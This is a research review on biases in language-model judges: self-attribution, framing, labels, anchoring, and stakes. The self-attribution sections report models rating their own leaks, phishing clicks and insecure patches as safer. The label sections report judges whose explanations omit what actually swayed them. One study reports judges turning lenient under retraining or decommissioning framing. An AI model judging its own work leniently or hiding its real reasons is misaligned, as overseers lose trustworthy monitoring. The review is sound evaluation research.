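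Style probably explains only part of self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that it returned when they removed stylistic differences more thoroughly. A judge may also prefer the points it chose to make.

A model can also give its own work a high mark because it is lenient with all work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three research agents reviewed their own papers and one another's. Every agent received its lowest marks from Codex and its highest from Kimi Code, so differences in strictness mattered more than favouritism.

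### One piece of work in three formats

To isolate self-attribution, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the work fixed and changed its place in the conversation. In the coding tests, the work was a patch, which is a change to a program that should fix a reported fault. The model rated it in three formats:

- **Fresh context (the baseline):** The patch appears in a user turn of a new conversation, as a proposed solution from an unspecified source.
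- **Previous turn:** The patch appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it.
- **Same turn:** The user asks the model to write a patch and rate it in a single reply.

In some tests the model rated a patch it had generated, and in others it rated someone else's patch, which the researchers had inserted into an assistant turn.

They report results for ten models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, and the two open-weight GPT-OSS models. (The paper also lists GPT-4o, but leaves it out of its ranking of models.) All of them were at least a year old by the end of 2026. The models rated several kinds of material:

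| Material | What the model rated |
|---|---|
| Reported faults in real software | Whether a patch was correct |
| The same faults, with planted comments that encouraged insecure code | The patch's security risk, and whether to approve it |
| Simulated office email, with pressure to leak documents | The risk of the model's own action |
| 200 prepared computer-use scenes, half with scam emails | The risk of an action the model had not chosen |
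| Exam questions and ethical dilemmas | The correctness or harmfulness of an answer, essay or story |

For the planted comments, the researchers kept only patches that followed the bad advice, so approving any of them was a mistake. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format presented it as their own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 when it appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

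The computer-use results are harder to interpret. In a fresh context, the model rates an action that someone might take, while in the other formats it rates one that has already happened. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the experimenters had forced them to click it. Some of that drop could be because the model had seen that nothing bad followed. The researchers also left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action. The model would probably have judged the action most harshly in those cases, so leaving them out may exaggerate the bias.

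### What happened to the ranking of good and bad code

The coding test has a better standard of comparison, because the software's own tests show whether each patch works. Khullar and colleagues used those results to calculate the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen correct patch higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and one that rates every correct patch above every faulty one scores 1.

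Suppose a judge rates three correct patches 9, 8 and 7, and three faulty ones 6, 4 and 2. In all nine pairings of a correct patch with a faulty one, the correct patch is rated higher, so the AUROC is 1. If every rating rises by one point, the AUROC stays at 1 because the order is unchanged. But if only the faulty patches' ratings rise, to 8, 5 and 3, one pair is tied and another is in the wrong order, and the AUROC falls to 7.5/9, or 0.83. AUROC therefore measures the judge's sensitivity, and is unaffected by how lenient the judge is overall.

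If the ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier sections, then d′ = √2 × z(AUROC). The table shows the results for patches the judge wrote itself.

| Format | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 3.3 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 | 2.0 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 | 1.7 |

Ratings rose mainly for faulty patches. Correct patches gained less, perhaps because they already scored well and had less room to rise, but the lower AUROC shows that more faulty patches now scored as high as correct ones or higher.

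The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Khullar and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and the baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high, since it implies that the reviewer could tell good code from bad almost perfectly without running the tests. Commenting on the researchers' online post, also called *Self-Attribution Bias*, a reader pointed out that almost all the models rated GPT-5's patches lower on average than those of the much weaker GPT-5 nano, and wondered whether the ratings carried much information. The AUROC figures come from a small part of the experiment, so other judges may separate good and bad code less well even in a fresh context.

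### Stated authorship, and work by another model

Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. When the patch was in a user turn, average risk ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten between prompts that attributed it to the model, to another model or to nobody. The large shifts came when the patch was in an assistant turn and the model had written it.

The bias was usually much weaker or absent when another model's patch was in the same place. In the coding test, AUROC for these patches was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. This counts against the idea that the follow-up question simply invites higher ratings. A reader of the post suggested that seeing the same content twice might cause the effect, but that should also raise the ratings of other models' patches. Models also showed little leniency towards their own patches in a fresh context.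 The bias therefore seems to require both familiar text and a place in the conversation that marks it as the model's own.

That combination makes the bias easy to miss. Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples, usually the work of people or other models, so the test can be accurate for those examples but reveal little about how the reviewer scores its own work. Suppose nearly every faulty patch in the test scores below 6, and the developer makes 6 the pass mark. When the model reviews patches it has just written, it might score the faulty ones two points higher, so those that would have scored 4 or 5 pass.

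The contrast between 0.99 and 0.92 may overstate the effect of authorship. According to the chart's caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same code as the outsider, so the judge changed along with the authorship. In the text, however, Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge in both cases. Broader comparisons, in which many models rated one another's patches, support the main finding, since the largest increases were mostly in cases where a model judged its own patch.

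Ratings also shifted in the prepared computer-use scenes, even though the models had produced none of them. For essays on ethical questions, the direction of the shift varied by model. Claude 3.5 Haiku became 0.74 points more favourable when an essay appeared to be its own, but seven of the ten models became harsher, including Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before it rated the risk of code did not consistently change the bias. The bias was sometimes weaker after longer reasoning, perhaps because the extra text made the patch less recognisable as the model's own recent work.

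For newer models, most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model is told who wrote the work. In April 2026, Anthropic described a test in which its Claude models graded records of an agent's behaviour, some of which showed misconduct. The prompt attributed each record either to Claude or to another company's model, but a small Claude model that was not being tested had written them all. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when the prompt named Claude as the author, especially if the model was also reminded that it was Claude itself. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points out of ten. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a clear bias of 0.1 points.

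These figures are reassuring for a model that grades other agents' records. They are much weaker evidence of how it would rate something it had just done, because the test used fixed records and a label, and Khullar and colleagues found the least bias under those conditions.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6's reviews of its own work in the original session with its reviews in a new one. The model had produced 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviews were scored on a 100-point scale that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. One review in the original session scored 27.1 and a review in a new session scored 28.6, a difference that could be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7, reliably lower than a review in a new session. The first difference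 may have been small because the errors were planted, so the model was not reviewing its own mistakes.

### Could the model have good reasons for its confidence?

A programmer who has just written a patch may know things a reviewer doesn't, such as which alternatives failed and why an odd-looking line is necessary. A model might also have good reasons to trust its own work, and if so, rating that work higher would be a sensible use of extra information rather than a bias.

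The AUROC results are evidence against this explanation for the coding test. AUROC fell because the extra confidence went mostly to patches that failed. If the model had evidence only that its patches usually work, it would have a reason to rate them all higher, but this wouldn't put more pairs in the wrong order. Useful information about particular patches should have helped it separate good ones from bad ones, which would have raised AUROC.

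The model also had little private information in the previous-turn format, because the researchers removed the hidden reasoning that had produced the patch. If general confidence in its own ability had caused the higher ratings, telling the model "you wrote this" should have raised them too.

The test could reveal harm from extra information but not much benefit, because the baseline of 0.99 left almost no room for the ranking to improve. On a harder task, the original conversation might contain a requirement that a fresh reviewer would miss, and knowing it could outweigh the bias. Song's experiment showed no such benefit. Fresh reviews given the original request as well as the finished work scored 23.8, compared with 28.6 for those given only the finished work, though that difference could be chance.

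AUROC cannot settle the matter for the risk ratings either, because Khullar and colleagues had no independent standard for ranking those actions. However, every insecure patch contained a vulnerability, so no private reason could justify approving one.

### Explaining a failure as the one who acted

A model that admits a failure may still disagree with an outside reviewer about what caused it. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on personal faults, which psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. For example, a driver who arrives late blames the traffic, while a colleague blames the driver's laziness.

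In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in language models. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures with no clear cause, such as a timeout that could come from a slow server or a badly chosen setting. Half involved a person and an agent, and the other half an agent that planned a task and another that carried it out. Each model read every account twice, once as the agent that had acted and once as an outside observer, with only the system message changed. Each time, it had to attribute the failure to either an internal fault or an external cause.

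In the table, "expected" is the percentage of accounts in which the model blamed circumstances when it took the actor's role and the agent when it took the observer's role. "Reverse" is the percentage with the opposite pattern.

| Model | Person and agent: expected | Person and agent: reverse | Two agents: expected | Two agents: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
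| GPT-5 mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

On average, models blamed circumstances for a larger share of failures when they took the actor's role. The increase was about 15 percentage points in the accounts with a person and 20 points in those with two agents. By McNemar's test, only GPT-5.1's 5-to-1 split could easily be due to chance.

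Li and colleagues take GPT-5.1's low figure as a sign that more capable models have less of this bias. But GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94% of the accounts with a person, so few of those accounts could show a difference between roles. When both parties were agents, GPT-5.1 showed the expected pattern as often as GPT-5 did.

The models' verdicts changed when the system message told them they had performed the task, although none of them had. Stated authorship, by contrast, hardly affected the ratings of patches. A reviewer can check a patch's properties, but these failures had no established cause, which may be why the assigned role had more influence on the verdicts. Without an established cause, the results also can't show whether the actor or the observer was closer to the truth.

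To train a model to stop showing this asymmetry, Li and colleagues needed failures with a known cause. They used questions about financial reports and databases, where one step finds the evidence and the next produces an answer. The cause is external to the answering model if necessary evidence is missing, and internal if the evidence is sufficient but the answer is wrong.

GPT-5.1 wrote sample explanations in which it started from the view of a defensive actor or a critical reviewer, checked that view against the evidence and then reached a conclusion. Both starting points had to lead to the same conclusion. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B to imitate these explanations, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for using the right format, identifying the right cause and answering the question correctly.

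The trained model, ReTAS, named the right cause in 71.2% of financial cases and 61.4% of database cases. The best untrained models in the comparison, which were larger, reached 54.9% and 55.6%. The comparison didn't include Qwen3-4B before training, so it doesn't show how much training improved it.

In the financial cases, a version of the model trained only to imitate the explanations showed the expected asymmetry 12.4% of the time, and reinforcement learning reduced this to 5.4%. In the database cases, the rate barely changed, from 10.6% to 10.2%. After reinforcement learning, changing the role still altered the model's explanation in 12.4% of financial cases and 21.9% of database cases, counting changes in any direction.

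The untrained models' asymmetry in these tests also comes partly from the prompt, which cast them as a defensive executor or a critical observer. After training, ReTAS checks the evidence despite such a role. But its training rewards naming the right cause, which requires someone to know that cause, and nobody knows what caused the 200 ambiguous failures.

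## Question wording, labels, stakes and the judge's character

One sentence in a system message, about whether a model had acted or observed, changed how the model explained a failure. A judge's prompt usually contains many more sentences that could have a similar effect. Besides the work being judged, it includes a question and often a rubric (a list of written criteria). It may also include information about who wrote the work, the score an earlier draft received, or the consequences of a bad verdict. Researchers have varied each of these while keeping the work the same.

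### Toxic or non-toxic

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges pairs of opposite questions about 3,300 items. For example, they asked whether a text was toxic and, in a separate prompt, whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge says "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Other pairs asked whether an answer was true, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a reply gave usable help with a prohibited goal. The judges gave a one-sentence reason before each verdict. The table shows how often some of them contradicted themselves, in percent.

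| Judge | Truth | Prohibited help | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 |
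| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 |

Randomness explains little of this, since GPT-5 mini's verdicts disagreed on only 0.8% of items when the researchers ran it three times on identical prompts. A judge that guessed at random would contradict itself half the time, and Qwen2.5 3B did worse than that because it tended to answer "no" to everything. Larger models aren't reliably more consistent. Qwen2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items, compared with 6% for the 7B model.

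GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B tend to contradict themselves in opposite ways. Let y be the share of items on which a judge says "yes" to both questions, and n the share on which it says "no" to both. The contradiction rate is y + n, and the judge's overall rate of "yes" differs from one half by (y − n)/2. Hwang and colleagues report both quantities, so we can work out y and n. GPT-5 said "no" twice in about four of every five contradictions, while Llama said "yes" twice in about four of every five. If these patterns hold for safety checks, GPT-5 will let some items through when asked whether they are harmful but stop the same items when asked whether they are harmless, and Llama will do the reverse.

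When two questions are exact opposites, as with "toxic" and "non-toxic", at least one verdict in each contradictory pair must be wrong. For prohibited help, however, one question was whether the reply "provided" concrete guidance and the other was whether it "avoided" doing so, and a vague reply can arguably do a bit of both. GPT-5 answered "yes" to both questions about a plan for a video game that glorified violence against civilians. Its reason for the first answer was that the plan listed specific design features, and its reason for the second was that the plan was too general to be of use. GPT-5's contradiction rate was five times as high for prohibited help as for toxicity, and some of that difference may come from the looser wording of the prohibited-help questions.

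### Questions that name an answer

A question can also suggest an answer by naming it. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. In one case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. Legal experts had classified this as a courts question. The prompt named either the right category ("Is this a courts question?") or a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?"), and the models then chose from several categories. The models were answering questions rather than grading answers, but a grader gets the same kind of prompt when asked, "Is the mistake in step three?"

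The table gives the accuracy of seven of the models, in percent, across law, finance and medicine.

| Model | Question names the right answer | Question names a wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9 | 27.5 | 60.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5 | 29.3 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 34.3 | 50.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6 | 47.7 | 33.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7 | 54.5 | 19.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3 | 55.0 | 15.3 |
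| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 61.0 | 6.3 |

With a neutral question, each of the nine models was right 55% to 62% of the time. Much of the small models' high accuracy in the first column therefore came from repeating the category in the question. The larger model in each family did this less. None of the models is recent or among the strongest, so the table is weak evidence of whether the question's wording would sway a leading model of late 2026.

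Kim and colleagues also attached evidence to a neutral question, as in "based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently". Even when the evidence pointed to a wrong category, the models were right 67% to 85% of the time, which is surprisingly better than they did with no evidence. The wording may sometimes have given the answer away, because in a yes-or-no example in the paper, the question with the misleading evidence still names the right category.

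Their most striking figure, that no model answered every yes-or-no variant correctly for even one case, needs more caution. Each case had about 60 variants, and the models were right on only 52% to 61% of individual questions, where guessing gives 50%. Half of the variants were negated, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" The expected reply was "no" if it was a courts question, but in ordinary English "no" can also mean "no, it isn't", and the models could not add an explanation. Multiple-choice questions avoid this ambiguity, and there the models got every variant right for 1% to 35% of cases.

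### Two rubric items with one meaning

Rubrics are full of negations and exceptions, and people often write them in the language of the service they are checking. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 criteria for a helper in an emotional support chat, each in four forms. For example, the affirmative form might require the helper to give a summary in the last turn, and the negated form would require the helper not to finish without one. The other two forms added a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice") or the matching exception. The affirmative and negated forms had the same meaning, as did the conditional and exception forms. Han and Kim wrote every version in both Korean and English.

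In October 2026, six inexpensive models judged 60 real chats translated into Korean and 144 short constructed chats. The table gives flip rates in percent. The first two columns compare forms with the same meaning on the constructed chats, and the last compares each item's Korean and English versions.

| Judge | Rephrased in Korean | Rephrased in English | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
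| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 11.5 | 5.2 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.6 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 | 10.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 24.3 | 9.7 | 20.9 |

These figures include ordinary variation between runs, which was largest for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that reasoned before answering, changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated forms in 3.5% of cases in Korean and never in English. The other models had reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level, so Han and Kim don't say whether Claude Opus 5.5's ability or its reasoning made the difference.

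Judges from different companies also agreed less when the rubric was in Korean. Han and Kim measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.745 with English rubrics and 0.687 with Korean ones. For negated items in the constructed chats, it was 0.78 in English and 0.51 in Korean.

Much of that last gap comes from a few criteria. For the closing summary, agreement on the negated item was 0.58 in English and slightly below zero in Korean. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the helper had summarised the conversation in the final turn, but still ruled that the helper had broken the rule against finishing without a summary. Sentences with two negatives are hard for people too. Clumsy Korean could be part of the cause, since Claude wrote all the items without human review. For seven of the twelve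 criteria, the differences between the languages on negated items were small, with agreement higher in English for some and in Korean for others.

Some disagreements were about what a rule meant. In 36 of the constructed chats, the client only hinted at the situation that would trigger an exception. GPT-5.4 nano applied the literal wording in about 90% of its verdicts, while the two Gemini models did so about half the time. Neither reading is a mistake unless the person who wrote the rubric has specified which one they want.

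### Labels for the author and the date

Unlike the question and the rubric, a label on the work often isn't part of the judge's task. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair, they added invented labels, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)", with the other response dated to 1950. They then swapped the labels and asked the judges again.

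The table shows the results for stories. The first number in each cell is how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first story when it had the favoured label than when it had the other label. The number in brackets is the percentage of the judge's explanations that mentioned the label.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author | Human over language model |
|---|---|---|---|
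| GPT-4o | 16 (0) | 8 (1.5) | 16 (0) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1) | 19 (3) | 7 (0) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0) | 35 (6.5) | 45 (1.5) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5) | 74 (13) | 25 (0) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0) | 65 (1.5) | 25 (0) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0) | 46 (5.5) | 11 (0) |

Some of these effects are very large. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's choice between two stories depended more on their invented dates than on the stories themselves. These preferences all go in the same direction, unlike the habit of answering "yes" or "no". Judges also tended to favour older authors, but by smaller amounts. Labels for gender and ethnicity had little effect, and its direction was inconsistent.

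Marioriyad and colleagues define their measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but their tables report the net difference described above, so the true flip rates may be higher. All six models are old, so the results don't show whether newer judges have the same preferences.

A careful reader might give some of these labels weight, since a scientific explanation from 1950 could well be out of date and an expert's answer is more likely to be right. GPT-4o favoured an "expert" answer over one from an unknown source by 18 points, compared with 7 points for an answer from an unspecified human. But the labels' effects averaged 18 points for factual questions and 23 for stories, and they should have been larger for factual questions if the judges were using labels as evidence of accuracy. Perhaps the stories in each pair were closer in quality, so that a slight preference could tip the choice.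 That would explain the larger effect on stories, but not why a date should count in a story's favour.

### Influences that the explanation leaves out

The judges rarely mentioned the labels that had changed their verdicts. A candid judge would only need to mention a label when it mattered, so a low rate of mentions doesn't prove concealment. GPT-4o's preference for educated authors moved its story verdicts by 8 points, so we would expect it to mention education in perhaps 8% of its explanations, but it did so in only 1.5%. The shortfall is beyond doubt for Claude 3 Haiku, which never mentioned the dates although they moved its verdicts by 71 points.

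Mentioning a label is also a poor sign that it influenced the verdict. On factual questions, Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. Gemma 3 27B mentioned it in 25%, with no net shift. Someone who audited these judges by reading their explanations would have worried about ethnicity and overlooked the dates.

The reply format may have contributed. The prompt asked the judge to choose a response first and then briefly explain why it was better, so the judge gave its reasons only after choosing. Because the question was about the merits of the chosen response, an answer mentioning that the other one was from 1950 would have been out of place. Asking the judge to reason before choosing and to list everything that affected its choice would be a fairer test of whether it reports such influences.

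### Scores from an earlier round

Many systems send a rejected draft back for revision and then judge it again, sometimes with the old score still in the prompt. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. They said 25% on average when the wheel showed 10, and 45% when it showed 65.

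In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges for this bias. The judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The plain prompt gave no history, a second described the text as a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark, but the prompt did not disclose this. Each judge scored each text 100 times under each prompt at four temperature settings.

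| Judge | Change in score, full history | Change in share of passes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For seven of the eight models, the drop in score was larger than the choice of texts could easily explain, though it was tiny for Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B. Average scores for code reviews hardly changed, while those for summaries, stories and factual answers fell by about 0.3.

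On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave lower scores when told that the text was a revision, even without seeing an earlier score. It gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note alone, and 4.36 when the earlier score and attempt number were added. The revision note therefore accounts for nearly a third of the total drop. The rest could come from the earlier score or the attempt number, which the researchers always added together. They chose this task because the effect was strong, so the proportions may not be typical.

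It is also unclear whether the value of the earlier score matters. On the creative writing task, GPT-4.1's choice of first digit hardly depended on whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues take this as a sign that having a history lowers the score, whatever number it contains. But on a summary they used for another test, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27. A straight-line fit gives a score of 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.2 after one of 3.9. The second figure is almost the same as the 4.2 GPT-4.1 gave with no history, which is the pattern ordinary anchoring would produce.

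A warning to disregard earlier scores removed the dependence on the number for that summary but not the drop, which was 0.46 with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three classes, such as compliant or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% of these correctly when the prompt included no history, 23.0% when the prompt said it was re-evaluating, and 11.3% when the prompt also included the old wrong label. The note about revision did not lower accuracy, but adding the label roughly halved it. For the other 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, adding a false label to the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the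 false label, so the warning seems to have worked for these labels, although it failed for numerical scores.

An earlier verdict can be legitimate evidence, and here it was fairly good evidence. Across all 441 messages, GPT-4.1 was right 48.8% of the time without any history, and the old classifier had been right 49.7% of the time, so it was reasonable for GPT-4.1 to give the classifier's labels some weight. But the experiment showed it only wrong labels, so following them could only lower its accuracy. If the researchers had shown it the classifier's real labels throughout, it would have lost 23 correct verdicts on the first group and probably gained some on the second. The stronger objection to leaving old scores in a prompt is that a second verdict that partly copies the first isn't an independent check, even if it is slightly more accurate.

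### What the verdict will lead to

Unlike an earlier score, the consequences of a verdict reveal nothing about the work. *Context Over Content* tested whether they matter anyway. Three judges, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, labelled 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. The baseline system message was just "You are a helpful AI assistant." Three other versions added what would happen to the models under evaluation:

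- **Retraining:** Models with consistently low scores would undergo mandatory retraining.
- **Decommissioning:** Models with consistently low scores would be permanently withdrawn.
- **Deployment:** Models with consistently high scores would go out to millions of users.

The measure, called verdict shift, is the percentage of responses labelled unsafe under one of these conditions minus the percentage under the baseline. A negative shift means the judge became more lenient. On the two safety datasets, each judge's average shift under each condition was between −2.2 and −3.5 points. The largest single shift was −9.8 points, when DeepSeek-R1 labelled 23.3% of subtly harmful responses unsafe under the deployment condition, compared with 33.1% under the baseline. Because this is the most extreme of 72 results, chance has probably exaggerated it.

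The paper's main evidence is that the judges became more lenient or didn't change in 58 of those 72 results (three judges, two datasets, four kinds of response and three conditions). The paper's detailed tables give a total of 56 instead, with the judges more lenient in 46 results, unchanged in 10 and stricter in 16. Six of the 10 unchanged results come from polite refusals that Qwen had never labelled unsafe, so it couldn't have become more lenient about them.

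Without the ties, 46 results were more lenient and 16 were stricter. But the results aren't independent, because each baseline is used in three comparisons. If a judge was unusually strict in one baseline run, all three conditions would look lenient. Averaging the three comparisons for each baseline leaves 24, of which 17 were more lenient, 5 stricter and 2 unchanged. Chance would produce a split this lenient less than 1% of the time, so there seems to be an effect. It is concentrated in one dataset, HarmBench, where 30 results were more lenient and 3 were stricter. In the other, WildGuard, the split was 16 to 13.

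The researchers had expected the deployment condition to make judges stricter, since mistakes would reach millions of people. They attribute the leniency to a habit of avoiding conflict that models learn when developers train them on human preferences. A simpler possibility is that any extra text in the system message makes judges more lenient. The baseline had no neutral sentence of similar length to rule this out, such as a note that the evaluation takes place every month. The three conditions described very different consequences but had about the same average effect, which is easier to explain if the content of the sentence hardly mattered.

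The stakes of a verdict don't show whether a response is harmful, but a judge might reasonably adjust its threshold for calling a response unsafe because of them. If a false alarm would shut down a good model, the judge should require more evidence before raising one. Qwen's verdicts on HarmBench under the decommissioning condition fit this pattern. It labelled 92% of overtly harmful responses unsafe, down from 96%, and 7.3% of good ones, down from 10%, so it still told the two apart almost as well. However, the same reasoning would call for a lower threshold before a wide release, and the judges raised it instead.

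*Context Over Content* also reports that DeepSeek-R1 never referred to the consequences in 4,560 written chains of reasoning. If so, reading its reasoning would not have revealed the influence. However, software searched for these references using a word list that included common words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Many of the responses described crimes and dangerous chemicals, so at least a few of these words would probably have appeared in the reasoning by chance. A count of exactly zero suggests that the software may not have read the reasoning properly. The detailed results also cover only about 3,460 of DeepSeek-R1's judgements under these conditions.

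### A language model as an appeals judge

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compares how much irrelevant facts sway GPT-4o and professional judges. It gave the model an appeal that earlier researchers had put to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal was based on a war crimes case and concerned whether to uphold a general's conviction for aiding another army's crimes. In different versions, precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant either regretted the war and worked for reconciliation or mocked the court. The defendant's likeability, unlike precedent, is not a proper reason to decide either way.

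The system message told GPT-4o that it was an appeals judge at the tribunal, and the model decided each of the four versions 25 times. When the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in 25 of 25 runs for the sympathetic defendant and 24 of 25 for the unsympathetic one. The human judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction every time but the sympathetic defendant's only 40% of the time. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, much as the students did. Other models gave largely similar results.

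Only 31 judges were spread across four versions of the case, so the 40% figure comes from a handful of people. The 100 runs of GPT-4o all come from a single model, so their agreement shows that it is consistent, not that many independent judges would agree. The trial judgment and the precedent were also too long for GPT-4o's prompt, so it worked from summaries it had written itself. A short summary of a precedent makes the rule easier to follow than a long opinion does. Posner and Saran also point out that sympathy may not be wholly irrelevant, because a judge could take remorse as a clue to what the defendant had intended.

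GPT-4o was a judge in every version, so none of this isolates the effect of the judging role. To measure that effect, an experimenter could give a model the same case file three times, once as a judge, once as a law student and once with no role, and ask each time whether the conviction should stand.

The models' failure to mention labels has a parallel in the human results. The federal judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, but none mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. They gave standard legal arguments, and someone who read just those reasons would have concluded that only the law had mattered.

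## Setting up a model as a judge or grader

A model judge's written reasons can leave out what influenced its verdict, so anyone who uses a model as a grader has to check the verdicts themselves for framing effects. A modest shift in the verdicts can do a lot of damage to whatever the developer builds on them, especially when most of the graded answers are wrong.

### From a lower threshold to a wrong ranking

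Suppose a developer uses a grader to check 1,000 answers, of which 300 are right, and the grader has the acceptance rates that Rabbani and colleagues measured for GPT-4o mini. When the prompt presents an answer as a statement, the grader accepts 60.2% of right answers and 19.7% of wrong ones. When the prompt attributes the answer to a speaker, it accepts 75.1% of right answers and 32.7% of wrong ones.

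| Prompt | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 181 | 138 | 319 (32%) | 57% |
| Speaker | 225 | 229 | 454 (45%) | 50% |

Two thirds of the 136 additional acceptances are wrong answers, simply because the pool contains more wrong answers than right ones. If 90% of the pool were right, the same change of prompt would lower the last column only from 96.5% to 95.4%. The change therefore does the most harm on hard tasks, where developers most need a grader.

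For a ranking, let p be the share of a system's answers that are right, and H and F the grader's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. The system's pass rate is

F + p(H − F).

If every system faces the same prompt, and H and F are the same for all of them, the systems are ranked correctly under either framing. The ranking can be wrong when the framing differs between systems, for instance when one system's answers arrive as chat transcripts and another's as bare statements. A system graded on chat transcripts with 30% right answers passes 45% of the time, while a system graded on statements with 50% right answers passes 40%. The second system would need about 63% right answers to match the first system's pass rate.

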